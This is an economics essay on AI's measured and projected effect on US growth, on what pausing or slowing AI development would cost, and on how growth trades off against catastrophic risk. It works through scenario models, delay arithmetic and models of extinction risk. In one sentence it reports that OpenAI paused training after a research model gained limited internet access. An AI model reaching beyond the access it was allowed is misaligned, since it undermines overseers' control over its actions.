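The top row is too high because American companies buy much of their computing equipment from Asia, although buildings and installation are mostly local. The other rows may also be too high, because the companies report worldwide spending, some of it is unrelated to AI, and part of the increase comes from higher memory chip prices. However, the table leaves out smaller builders, whose spending rose from $17 billion to $38 billion in 2025. A reasonable estimate is that building AI directly added a few tenths of a percentage point to GDP growth in 2025 and perhaps half a point in 2026. If GDP grows by about 2.5 percent in 2026, that would be around a fifth of that growth.

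The economy would not necessarily have grown that much less without AI. According to the Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026), data-centre investment pushes interest rates up, while lower housing investment counteracts the pressure for now. If higher rates are one reason people build fewer houses, the drop in housebuilding has offset some of AI's contribution to growth. Spending by people whose wealth has risen with the stock market adds to that contribution. Investment adds to growth only while it keeps rising, so if the five companies spent $755 billion again in 2027, the direct contribution would be zero.

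The second contribution, from using AI, is smaller so far. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026), Carollo, Crane and two other economists at the Federal Reserve Board conclude that AI's effects on aggregate productivity growth appear small, and that the recent pickup probably reflects causes that predate the spread of generative AI. They finished most of the work in June, before the strong third quarter.

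The industry closest to AI shows signs of an effect on productivity. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) finds that since generative AI arrived, productivity in information businesses has grown much faster than usual and than in the economy as a whole. But a single industry has a limited effect on national growth. If it made up a twentieth of the economy and its productivity grew 5 percentage points faster than before, national growth would rise by a quarter of a point. Some of the gain may also come from selling AI, since Carollo and colleagues find that companies making AI models now account for a noticeable part of the software industry's output.

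### Who uses AI, and who profits

A quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). The share is above 60 percent among computing and publishing firms. Gallup (2026), in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, found that 53 percent of employees use AI at work at least a few times a year and 16 percent use it daily. Both findings can be true because an employee can use AI without the firm adopting it. Carollo and colleagues also find that use is growing quickly but that most firms use AI lightly or not at all.

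AI use has grown more than its effect on profits. In McKinsey's survey, *The state of AI in 2026*, 37 percent of companies reported any effect from AI on their operating profit, the same share as before. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) finds that firms discussing productivity with investors increasingly mention AI, although its effects are not clear in aggregate data.

In Federal Reserve research reported by Fortune (2026), executives perceived larger productivity gains than the researchers could measure from indicators such as revenue. The researchers attributed the difference to "delayed output realizations", meaning that the extra output has yet to arrive. Executives who have paid for AI may also overestimate its benefits, and the comparison cannot show which explanation is right.

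### Why output lags behind capability

Slow diffusion is the simplest explanation. Suppose AI could make 30 percent of all work 30 percent cheaper, but people used it for only a tenth of that work. If labour receives 60 percent of income, Acemoglu's method gives a total gain of 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.3, or about half a percent, which is less than 0.2 percentage points a year over three years. Using today's models four times as much would quadruple the gain, while better models would add little if people kept using them as rarely.

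Diffusion can be only part of the explanation, because firms that already use AI often report no extra profit. They may need to reorganise first, as factories did for electricity. An insurer whose staff write reports in half the time gains little if each report still waits a week for a manager's signature. Redesigning the process also takes working hours that produce nothing to sell, so measured productivity can fall before it rises. Weak links, the tasks that AI doesn't yet do well, similarly limit gains across the economy, but reorganisation cannot remove them.

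GDP also misses some benefits. Someone who has a chatbot draft a simple will instead of paying a lawyer is better off, yet GDP falls by the lawyer's fee. The same is true of much of what people do with AI at home. GDP misses less of the benefit to businesses, since their savings should eventually show up in it through extra output or lower prices.

If slow diffusion or the need to reorganise explains the gap, existing AI can still deliver further gains. If weak links explain it, further gains will come only if future systems can do the missing tasks. Naam's comparison suggests that part of the gap may exist because benchmarks make AI look more useful than it is. The evidence for slow diffusion is the most direct because surveys measure it, and nobody has comparable measurements for the other explanations.

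### Anthropic's three scenarios

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic in September 2026, models what AI might do to the American economy by 2030. It assumes the economy would grow 2 percent a year without AI. The model's inputs are how much work AI can affect, how often people use it for that work, how much it saves, how much of that use replaces workers and how many new tasks appear. The elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is set at 0.5.

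| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP in 2030, compared with no AI | 1.6 percent higher | 8.3 percent higher | 32.4 percent higher |
| Yearly growth by 2030 | Less than half a point extra | About twice the normal rate | 15 percent |
| Workers' share of income (60 percent now) | 59.4 percent | 56.1 percent | 45.2 percent |

In the substantial scenario, AI affects 30 percent of the work people do, people use it for 40 percent of that work, and it cuts costs there by about 36 percent (0.45 in logarithms). The resulting TFP gain is about 3 percent. GDP rises by much more because automation raises the return on capital, which attracts investment. With the paper's parameters, the capital stock grows by about 14 percent, which adds roughly another 5 points to GDP. Nearly two thirds of the GDP gain therefore depends on people building the extra capital in time.

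In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. Nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed, and those still working earn 11.5 percent less than they would have without AI. Wages in other occupations are 34 percent higher. The model stops in 2030 mainly because it leaves out advances in robotics.

Almost all of the difference between the scenarios arises after 2027, so we cannot tell from 2026 productivity figures which of them, if any, the economy is following. Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios. Some of their reviewers thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated what was already in the data.

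#### Why research adds so little

Even in the extreme scenario, faster research raises the level of technology in 2030 by only 0.6 percent. The effect is small because the model sets the research budget as a share of GDP that AI does not change, so AI expands research only by making the whole economy richer. When GDP is 32 percent higher, research input is too. Under the usual estimate from Bloom and colleagues' work, this eventually raises the stock of ideas by about 10 percent, but most of the increase takes decades.

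This calculation does not separately account for a laboratory whose AI does half its experiments. If AI directly doubled research input everywhere, the same formula implies that the stock of ideas would eventually rise by 27 percent, excluding any feedback from better AI to faster research. Korinek and colleagues say their research effects are "likely a lower bound", and more than one reviewer agreed. Korinek also co-authored Davidson and colleagues' paper, whose simulation reached a singularity within six years, so the small effect here reflects a choice of model more than a considered forecast.

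Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* presents a model built by five economists on the company's own Economics team. Anthropic sells the technology they are studying and has an interest in making it seem valuable, although a scenario with mass unemployment does little to promote it. Outside economists, including Acemoglu and Moll, commented on a draft without endorsing it. The paper lists its equations and assumptions, so a sceptical reader can replace any of them.

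#### What the public expects

The team also surveyed 10,980 American adults in August. The questions covered when AI would be able to do eight cognitive tasks, how widely people would use it, how productive it would make them, how much it would do alone and how long displaced workers would need to find new jobs. With the typical answers as inputs, the model produces a result close to the substantial scenario, with GDP about 10 percent higher in 2030 and unemployment around 5 percent. About a tenth of respondents held views in line with the extreme scenario.

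The 10 percent figure combines the public's expectations about AI with the economists' assumptions about everything else, including that research plays a small role. The survey did not ask people to predict GDP.

### Expectations inferred from investment

Wachter and Wachter use their spending figures to infer how much the companies expect AI productivity to rise. A profit-maximising firm builds data centres until the last one only just pays for itself. In their model, the most profitable amount of AI capital is proportional to productivity in the AI industry, so a large jump in investment implies a large jump in expected productivity. The $1,090 billion they estimate for 2027 is justified only if AI productivity rises to about 2.7 times its earlier level.

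This one jump adds 5 percentage points to cumulative GDP growth by 2030. In the model, another jump of the same size has a 50 percent chance of happening in each of two later years. If both happen, the total addition is 58 points and AI makes up 39 percent of the economy, compared with 8 percent if neither does. These results are roughly what you get by taking an industry that starts at 3 percent of the economy and multiplying its size by 2.7, once in the lowest case and three times in the highest. Even the lowest case is far above Acemoglu's estimate.

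One advantage of this method is that the companies are risking their own money. But it measures only what they expect, and they could be wrong, as investors in telecommunications were in the 1990s. The companies may also be competing for the same customers. If Google builds data centres to keep advertisers from moving to a rival, the spending can be worthwhile for Google without adding much to GDP. No company had given official spending plans for 2027 when Wachter and Wachter made their estimate.

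Past forecasts about AI have more often been too low than too high. Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The public and superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also expected too little, but by a smaller margin, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd himself had predicted that AI would solve 32 percent of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and models reached 94 percent by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, they reached $100 billion by July.

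This is a good reason to distrust forecasts that assume AI will soon stop improving or that few people will pay for it. It is much weaker evidence about GDP, because Todd scored capabilities and revenue, not GDP. Even if every customer were American, $100 billion would equal only about 0.3 percent of US GDP. Much of that money comes from other businesses. When a bank pays for an AI service, the national accounts usually treat the payment as a cost of banking, so GDP rises only if the bank produces more as a result.

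## What slowing AI would cost (2023 to December 2026)

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months, but none did. By late 2026 the head of Anthropic, an AI laboratory, was asking for a slower pace, and critics were warning that slowing AI would mean giving up most future growth.

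Supporters of a pause often say they favor technology in general and make an exception for AI because its risks are unusual. Critics reply that stopping AI would eventually amount to stopping technology. In simple growth models, AI that can replace human workers speeds up growth tenfold or more. If those models are right, AI will eventually be behind nearly all innovation and improvement in living standards. The critics compare pausing AI today to pausing electricity in 1880, which would have held back most later inventions.

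The AI policy researcher Séb Krier argues that because growth compounds, a pause would forgo enormous value over time even if AI adds very little to growth. If income per person grows by 2.1 percent instead of 2 percent in a single year, people stay 0.1 percent richer in every later year. Krier infers that a pause would also leave more people in extreme poverty and cause deaths by delaying medical advances. Krier allows that some kind of pause may deserve consideration in some circumstances, but says the evidence for it would have to be strong.

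*Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), by the White House Council of Economic Advisers, asks whether AI could leave some countries far behind, as the Industrial Revolution left those that did not industrialise. It collects estimates that AI will raise GDP by between 1 percent and more than 45 percent. Nearly all of these, such as Goldman Sachs's 7 percent after ten years, are level effects, so a country that missed out would not keep falling further behind. The exception is Robin Hanson's 2001 estimate that growth would reach 45 percent a year if machines could do every human task. At that rate, a country still growing at 2 percent would have half the income of a rival that started out equally rich after two years.

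The critics' argument that slowing AI would cause stagnation holds only if growth from everything except AI is close to zero, the gains from AI require more capable models rather than wider use of existing ones, and the slowdown lasts.

### Growth from everything except AI

Even if AI accounted for nearly all growth, growth without it would not necessarily be near zero. If AI raised growth from 2 percent to 20 percent a year, it would provide nine tenths of all growth, but without it the economy would still grow at today's rate of 2 percent.

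Growth would approach zero only if the other sources of growth had faded too. Jones's work suggests that these will fade, but probably not before the next century. Jones and Tonetti's 87 percent is the loss from freezing all automation, not just AI, so it doesn't contradict this.

A cap on new models would also leave the old ones running, so laboratories could keep using them for research. A halt would be more dangerous after a long period of dependence on AI. If few people trained as scientists because AI did the work, and AI then stopped improving, the economy might have neither better AI nor enough researchers to compensate. This risk applies much more to a halt decades from now than to one in 2027.

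### Better models or wider use

People debating a pause disagree about what would happen if AI stopped becoming more intelligent in 2027. One participant online still expects American growth to rise well above 5 percent a year, because AI may already be intelligent enough to run general-purpose robots. The remaining problems would then be ordinary engineering, such as choosing which robots to mass-produce and training them for particular jobs. This participant expects robots to take over at least 10 percent of manual work by 2030 even with a pause.

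Another participant doubts that robots will do so with or without a pause. Many pause proposals would limit the supply of AI chips, which robot makers need too. Scarce chips would make it more expensive to train robots in computer simulations, one of the main training methods. They would slow robotics less than chatbots, though, because robotics is short of data from the physical world more than computing power.

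Even if the optimistic forecast for robots came true, robots alone would not raise annual growth to 5 percent by 2030. Pay for work that people must do in person is roughly a third of GDP, assuming it makes up half of all pay. If robots did a tenth of that work at no cost, productivity would rise by about 3 percent. Spread over three years, and with the extra investment that higher productivity attracts, that gain would raise annual growth from 2 percent to about 3.5 percent.

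Wider use of software offers larger gains. In the "substantial" scenario published by Anthropic, people use AI for 40 percent of the work it can affect, which raises productivity by about 3 percent. If they used it for all of that work and saved as much each time, the gain would be about 8 percent, even without better models. But this would raise the level of productivity, not its long-run growth rate. The same would be true of using these models in research, as long as people still had to do some of the tasks. More capable models therefore matter less for growth in the next decade than the critics suppose, and much more for growth after that.

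How much progress a pause would stop also depends on its rules. In *How much "benefit" does a pause/pace cost us?*, Guthmann (2026) imagines a pause in which companies publish their best models and train no new ones, but teams may still adjust the published models, using perhaps a hundredth of the original computing power each year. Guthmann had seen no good analysis of how much benefit the world would lose per year under these rules. Banning all further training would increase the loss.

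### The arithmetic of delay

Most proposals to slow AI would delay better systems rather than rule them out. The cost of a delay depends on whether AI has a level effect or a growth effect.

Suppose AI brings a one-off GDP gain of 8.3 percent, as in Anthropic's substantial scenario. If the gain arrives a year late, a country loses 8.3 percent of one year's GDP, which for the United States is about $2.5 trillion, or $7,500 per person. It loses nothing after that, because income is then the same as it would have been without the delay. The total loss is the same if the gain is gradual. If the 8.3 percent arrives in four equal yearly steps, each a year late, the country loses about 2.1 percent of GDP in each of four years.

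Now suppose AI permanently raises growth from 2 percent to 4 percent. If the rise comes a year late, the economy grows by 2 percent that year instead of 4, so income is about 2 percent lower for good (1.02/1.04 is 0.981). The gap doesn't widen after that, because both paths grow at 4 percent. People reach any given income about six months later, not a full year, because the economy kept growing during the delay.

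If a government blocks the same rise for 35 years, income ends up at half of what it could have been. That is an enormous loss but not stagnation, because income still doubles over those 35 years.

The next table shows how much lower income would be for good with other growth rates, assuming 2 percent growth until AI's effect arrives.

| Growth with AI | 90 days late | One year late | 35 years late |
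|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 16% |
| 4% | 0.5% | 1.9% | 49% |
| 10% | 1.8% | 7.3% | 93% |
| 30% | 5.8% | 22% | More than 99.9% |

If AI would cause explosive growth, even a short delay costs a large share of income, and a ban lasting decades costs almost all of it. In the bottom row, though, people still reach any given income only about eleven months later after a one-year delay.

The critics' fear of stagnation is most realistic if a lasting ban comes when the economy is already slowing. If growth without AI had already fallen to 0.5 percent a year, people would be only 19 percent richer after 35 years, and 70 percent poorer than they would have been with 4 percent growth.

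A temporary pause could turn into a lasting one. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* gives the example of Germany, which announced a three-month moratorium on nuclear energy after the Fukushima accident in 2011. Germany went on to close all its reactors, the last in 2023. Governments could also write a permanent ban into law from the start, as many have done for human cloning.

A pause might also cost less than the table shows, because AI could later catch up to where it would have been without the pause. The 2 percent loss is permanent only if AI never catches up. Chipmakers would probably keep improving chips during a ban on training, and researchers could keep testing ideas on small models. When training resumed, the first new models might be much better than the last ones trained before the ban.

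The large gains may also be a long way off if they have to wait for the weak links, as Jones expects. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* describes a debate in which Matthew Barnett's median forecast for American growth above 5 percent was between 2035 and 2040, and Ege Erdil's was between 2055 and 2060. Even with gains that distant, a delay today would have a cost if every later advance builds on this year's, because stopping for a year now would postpone a boom in 2040 by a year. But people in 2027 would notice little, and most of the cost would fall on later people who would be richer than people are today.

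### Two attempts to put a price on it

The figures behind Krier's argument come from Clancy's *A little progress is worth a trillion dollars*, which estimates the value of slightly faster progress. It starts with American income of about $90,000 per person. One year of growth at 2.1 percent instead of 2 percent makes each person $90 a year richer. The average American is about 40 and has perhaps 25 years left to work, so the total gain for 340 million people is $765 billion.

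Clancy assumes that health also improves 5 percent faster in that year. American life expectancy has usually risen by about 0.1 years a year, so each person gains another 0.005 years, or 1.8 days. The US health department's lowest value for a year of life is $282,000, which makes those days worth $479 billion in all. Income and health together come to about $1.2 trillion. This rough sum leaves out population growth, people not yet born and any discount for later benefits, but a fuller model that includes them gives the same total under Clancy's default settings.

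Both versions assume that many people share the gains and that a lead in technology lasts. But in the semi-endogenous model, a lead gradually shrinks. If φ is −2 and growth is 2 percent, half of it disappears in about twelve years, which would cut the $765 billion almost in half.

We can use the same method to price a delay. If AI would have doubled both economic growth and the yearly gain in life expectancy, a year's delay would cost about $25 trillion, which is twenty times the value of Clancy's example and four fifths of a year's American GDP. A two-week delay would cost nearly $1 trillion. If AI adds only 0.07 percentage points to annual growth, as Acemoglu estimated, a year's delay would cost less than $1 trillion. The value of a little progress is a well-supported reason to take delays seriously, but we can't use it to work out how much progress a particular delay would forgo.

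Share prices offer another approach. One investor modelled a two-year pause starting in 2028, in which an international agency restricts every data centre above a limit set by the best AI released in 2026. The model assumes that:

- spending on AI training falls by 90 percent, and AI improves a fifth as fast as it would have;
- after the pause, remaining regulation holds progress to half its unrestricted rate;
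- without a pause, economic growth would have climbed to 30 percent a year by 2040.

The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, immediately falls 28 percent, a loss of about $20 trillion. A year later it is 18 percent below its starting level. Companies outside AI lose 12 percent of their value at first and then recover almost completely.

The length of the pause makes little difference to the immediate fall, which is 27.5 percent for a one-year pause and 29.6 percent for a four-year one. Most of the lost revenue comes after training resumes. In 2030, fast-growing AI businesses earn $1.7 trillion with the pause and $3.8 trillion without it, but by 2040 the figures are $26 trillion and $200 trillion. Since $200 trillion is more than the world's annual output today, the result depends heavily on the assumption of explosive growth, which the investor adopted as a guess about what markets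 will believe in 2028. Share prices reflect only expected profits, whereas much of AI's value may go to customers through lower prices.

### What companies proposed and did in 2026

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, signed *Pacing the Frontier (2026)*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, so granting the request would reduce growth very little.

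Two months later Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, did ask for slower progress, though he stressed that pacing did not mean halting. He thought the 2023 proposal had made little sense, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. By 2026 he believed even an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities would be very valuable.

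In November, Amodei (2026) outlined a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that would include risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators working inside the companies. It would also make a company wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He still called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable".

Anthropic adopted a 14-day version of the wait as an experiment, and that period could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The company also delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic mainly wanted time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment.

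OpenAI twice stopped some work altogether. In August it announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*. It also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI described the second pause in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026).

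The next table estimates what each measure would cost if AI would otherwise raise growth from 2 to 4 percent. The estimates assume that each measure delays AI progress everywhere for as long as the measure lasts, so they overstate the cost of measures that one company takes alone.

| Measure | Length | Income lost for good |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's September pause | 11 days | 0.06% |
| Anthropic's wait, for each model | 14 days | 0.07% |
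| Anthropic's delay to pretraining | 6 weeks | 0.2% |
| Amodei's proposed legal wait, for each model | 60 to 90 days | 0.3% to 0.5% |
| The extra time Amodei hopes for | 1 to 2 years | 1.9% to 3.8% |

Waits add up when they apply to every model. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate and optimistically supposes that six more generations of models would come before AI reached a critical level. Over six generations, Anthropic's 14-day wait would total twelve weeks and cost 0.4 percent of income, while the proposed legal wait would total 12 to 18 months and cost 1.9 to 2.8 percent. Customers could use each new model during the wait, which applies only to research on later models.

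The same wait slows progress much more when AI is improving quickly. If companies need six months to produce a new generation, waiting another 60 to 90 days reduces the pace of progress by a quarter to a third. If AI eventually lets them do it in one month, the wait reduces the pace by two thirds to three quarters. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers produce eight times as much code as they did on average from 2021 to 2025, so shorter development times are at least plausible. A rule that reduces growth only slightly at today's pace could therefore reduce it much more during an intelligence explosion, which is when the rule's supporters most want it to apply.

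David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", in which an industry uses regulation for its own benefit, often to keep out competitors (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, December 2026). *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) supports regulation but opposes letting Amodei shape it, because Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares. If rules did protect a few large companies, AI would probably cost more and spread more slowly, a loss that the delay arithmetic leaves out. Audits and risk assessments could protect large companies because they burden small firms more. The waiting period seems less likely to do so, because it applies when a model moves well ahead and so gives followers time to catch up.

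### The short-run risk from falling investment

Apart from its effect on technology, a slowdown could also hurt the economy within a year or two by reducing spending on data centres. The research firm Capital Economics estimates that a retreat from AI investment would take about 0.3 percentage points off American growth, according to EconoTimes' *Capital Economics Says AI Pullback Could Slow U.S. Growth Without Recession* (2026). The firm does not expect a recession if demand for AI services holds up. Data centres take a long time to build, so developers would have reason to finish current projects. Much of the equipment is imported, so Taiwan and South Korea, which supply it, would probably suffer more than the United States. Capital Economics expects AI investment to fall in 2028 in any case.

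Some commentators subtract data-centre construction from GDP growth and conclude that the economy would barely grow without it. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, objects that this calculation assumes the rest of the economy would stay the same. The workers and money now devoted to AI would otherwise be used elsewhere. Some would probably return to housebuilding, although the change would take time. An electrician can switch from wiring data centres to wiring flats more easily than a designer of AI chips can find equally productive work.

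Falling share prices are probably a bigger danger than idle builders. Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, uses the standard estimate that people spend about 2 cents less for every dollar they lose in the stock market. A $10 trillion fall would cut consumption by about $200 billion, or 0.65 percent of GDP, which Bivens thinks would probably not cause a recession if the economy was otherwise healthy. The $20 trillion loss in the investor's model would cut consumption by about 1.3 percent of GDP, which could cause a recession if growth was already weak. The 2008 crash did more damage for its size because half the lost wealth was in housing, where each dollar lost reduces spending two or three times as much.

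The effect on data centres also depends on how a government slows AI. With a 60-to-90-day wait, companies would need nearly as many data centres as before, because they would still be running models for customers. A cap on computing power would make many planned data centres pointless.

### One country or all of them

When one company slows down, the economy loses very little because customers can buy from its rivals, but the company may lose a lot. Amodei considers six weeks a substantial delay because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

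A small country that stopped developing AI would mainly lose the profits and jobs of its AI companies, because it could still buy AI from abroad. It would fall far behind only if it also restricted the use of AI or if other countries refused to sell. According to White House figures, private AI funding from 2013 to 2024 was more than $470 billion in the United States and about $50 billion in the European Union. That gap is therefore a better indicator of who will earn the profits from AI than of who will benefit from using it.

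Poor countries could fall behind even if they adopted AI freely. The Council of Economic Advisers cites research by Alonso and colleagues in which AI raises American GDP by 4.7 to 19.5 percent. The gain is largest, and the gap with poorer countries widens, if AI mainly replaces unskilled workers. Those workers' low wages are often a poor country's main attraction for investors. Slowing AI everywhere would delay that widening.

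The United States is harder to replace than a small country because so many of the leading developers are there. If it slowed alone, AI would advance at the pace of the next best developers, and American firms might later have to buy from them. A long slowdown by one country would also do less over time to hold back AI worldwide, while that country kept bearing the cost. The White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* puts the cost of training Grok 4, released in July 2025, at about $490 million. If the cost of training a model of a given quality keeps falling by 60 percent a year, as Besiroglu reported, a model equal to Grok 4 would cost about $31 million after three years and $5 million after five, which many more countries could afford.

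If every country slowed down, none would fall behind, but the world would bear the full cost of the delay. An agreement to slow down would also be hard to reach. *Stop AI now* calls for a complete halt but concedes that the United States, China and others would probably need a long time to agree on one, and that the United States could pause sooner alone. Anthropic has suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI. According to Scientific American, the company thinks a pause would hold only if the leading laboratories took part and could show that they had slowed down.

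A worldwide delay would also harm some people far more than the averages suggest. A person whose income rises a year late loses little over a lifetime, but anyone who dies in the year before a cure arrives gets no benefit from it. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

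## Growth weighed against catastrophic risk (2003 to 2026)

The estimates so far of the losses from delay assume that AI goes well whenever it arrives. Many AI researchers think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, possibly human extinction. If slower progress makes that less likely, it may leave people better off on average, even though AI's benefits reach them later.

Suppose AI would raise growth from 2 to 4 percent a year but carries a 10 percent risk of extinction. Delaying it by a year permanently lowers income by 1.9 percent. If we count extinction as zero income, the delay raises expected income only if it cuts the risk below about 8.2 percent. But if AI would raise growth to 30 percent, a year's delay lowers income by 22 percent, so it reduces expected income even if it removes the risk completely. Few people would accept that conclusion, which rests on treating an extra dollar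 as equally valuable however rich people already are.

AI's risks could be high even if growth forecasts are low. Jones argues that weak links slow AI's benefits but may speed up its risks, because an attacker may need to break only one. An AI that is superhuman at writing software might add little to growth but still help an attacker hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

### How much risk growth can justify

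Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, published in its final form in 2024, asks how long a society should use an AI that makes everyone richer but might kill them all. In the simplest version, AI raises consumption per person by 10 percent a year, and each year of use carries a fixed chance δ of extinction. Another year is worth the risk as long as

g ≥ δ × v

where g is the growth rate and v is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Americans consume about $40,000 each, and economists typically value a year of life at about $250,000, so v is now about 6. It rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and an extra dollar matters less to them. Society should therefore stop using the AI when v reaches g/δ. If δ is 1 percent, that happens when v is 10.

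How soon v reaches 10 depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. With logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, and v is 6 plus the natural logarithm of consumption relative to today's. That logarithm reaches 4 when consumption is 55 times today's level, which takes 40 years at 10 percent growth. The chance of extinction during those 40 years is 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33 percent.

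The parameter γ measures the curvature of utility and equals 1 in the logarithmic case. If γ is 2, well-being at consumption *c* is 7 − 1/c, where today's consumption is 1. Well-being is 6 today and approaches 7 as consumption grows without limit. The value of v is then 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption is 57 percent above today's. Society should stop at that point, after only 4.5 years, having accepted a 4 percent risk of extinction.

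If δ is 2 percent instead of 1, g/δ is 5, which is below v, so society should not use the AI at all with either value of γ. With logarithmic utility, raising δ from 1 to 2 percent therefore reduces the time society should use the AI from 40 years to zero, and Jones made up both values of δ for illustration.

In a second model, society faces the whole risk of extinction at once when it adopts AI. Without AI, consumption keeps growing at 2 percent. The table gives the largest risk worth accepting.

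| γ | 10 percent growth | 10 percent growth, lives twice as long | Infinite consumption at once | Infinite consumption, lives twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

The largest risk worth taking for infinite consumption depends partly on how fast the economy would grow without AI. In Jones's formula with γ at 2, that limit rises from 7.1 to 11.4 percent if ordinary growth has slowed to half a percent a year, and it only doubles, to 14.3 percent, if growth has stopped completely.

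Longer lives make a much bigger difference. If AI halves the yearly death rate, the limit rises from 4.9 to 29 percent with 10 percent growth and γ at 2. Extra years of life do not lose their value the way extra consumption does, and a lower risk of dying from disease directly offsets a higher risk of dying from AI.

Giving the future more weight can therefore raise or lower the acceptable risk of extinction. In one of Jones's examples with infinite consumption, it lowers the limit from 7.1 to 3.1 percent if lifespans stay the same, but raises it from 30 to 91 percent if they double. Jones also treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population. Many people think extinction is worse, and treating it that way would lower all these limits.

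### Paying to reduce the risk

Society can also spend money to make AI safer. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) starts with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent. American policymakers value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person. If the risk is spread over two decades, that could justify spending 5 percent of GDP a year, depending on how well the spending works. In most versions of Jones's fuller model, spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year is justified even if future generations are given no weight.

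We can apply the same value to a delay. If AI brings a one-off gain of 8.3 percent of GDP, a year's delay costs about $7,500 per person, so it is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by at least 0.075 percentage points. If AI would instead raise growth from 2 to 4 percent, the delay costs someone with an income of $90,000 and 40 years to live about $70,000, assuming future income is discounted at the rate it grows, and the risk must fall by at least 0.7 points to justify the delay.

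Neither sum includes people who die waiting for a cure. Tom Houlden extended Jones's earlier model, from *‘The AI Dilemma’*, to let society pause while safety improves. In August 2025 he corrected an error in the code and found that pausing was best for some input values.

### Why faster growth might be safer

Jones's earlier model assumes that a society without advanced AI faces no risk of extinction. But nuclear weapons already exist, and people may soon be able to engineer deadly pathogens. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) call the danger from existing technologies "state risk". If technology stagnated permanently and this risk stayed at 0.1 percent a year, humanity would have a 90 percent chance of surviving a century but only a 37 percent chance of surviving a thousand years, and catastrophe would eventually be certain.

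Faster progress can lower this risk in two ways. People spend less time at each dangerous level of technology, and a richer society is willing to pay more for safety. With the values Trammell and Aschenbrenner use in their simulation, the yearly risk is proportional to

A × x²

where A is the level of technology and *x* is the share of potential consumption that people keep instead of giving it up for safety. Actual consumption is A × x. If technology doubles and *x* stays the same, risk doubles too. But if people keep their old standard of living and spend the whole gain on safety, *x* halves, and the yearly risk falls by half.

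Poor societies prefer to consume, so risk rises at first. Once people have enough, they prefer safety, and risk falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a similar pattern that economists have proposed for pollution. In their model, humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if γ is above 1. The curvature that made Jones cautious about AI makes Trammell and Aschenbrenner more optimistic about growth, because people who gain little from extra consumption will spend more on safety.

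In their simulation, humanity has about a 65 percent chance of surviving indefinitely, and jumping ten years ahead in technology raises this by only 0.7 percentage points. The jump would do more harm than good if it carried more than about a 1.1 percent risk of catastrophe itself.

This is most likely to happen when the danger comes from developing a technology rather than having it, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner call "transition risk". Speed doesn't change the total risk if each experiment is equally dangerous whenever it happens, but rushing can raise it if running many experiments at once makes each of them more dangerous. Shared safety measures, such as monitoring wastewater for new diseases, can offset this because they protect against every laboratory at once.

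Their main result also concerns technology as a whole. Slowing AI while vaccines and other protective technologies advance might well make people safer, unless those technologies come to depend on AI.

Governments might also fail to buy safety as they grow richer. In a discussion of an early draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, Carl Shulman objected that countries may build dangerous weapons out of fear of being conquered, however rich they are. David Thorstad objected, in a summary of *High risk, low reward*, that the early version made risk depend on consumption, when technology is the more plausible cause. The 2024 model makes risk depend on technology directly, which addresses Thorstad's objection but not Shulman's. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that a severe and lasting failure of policy could reverse their result.

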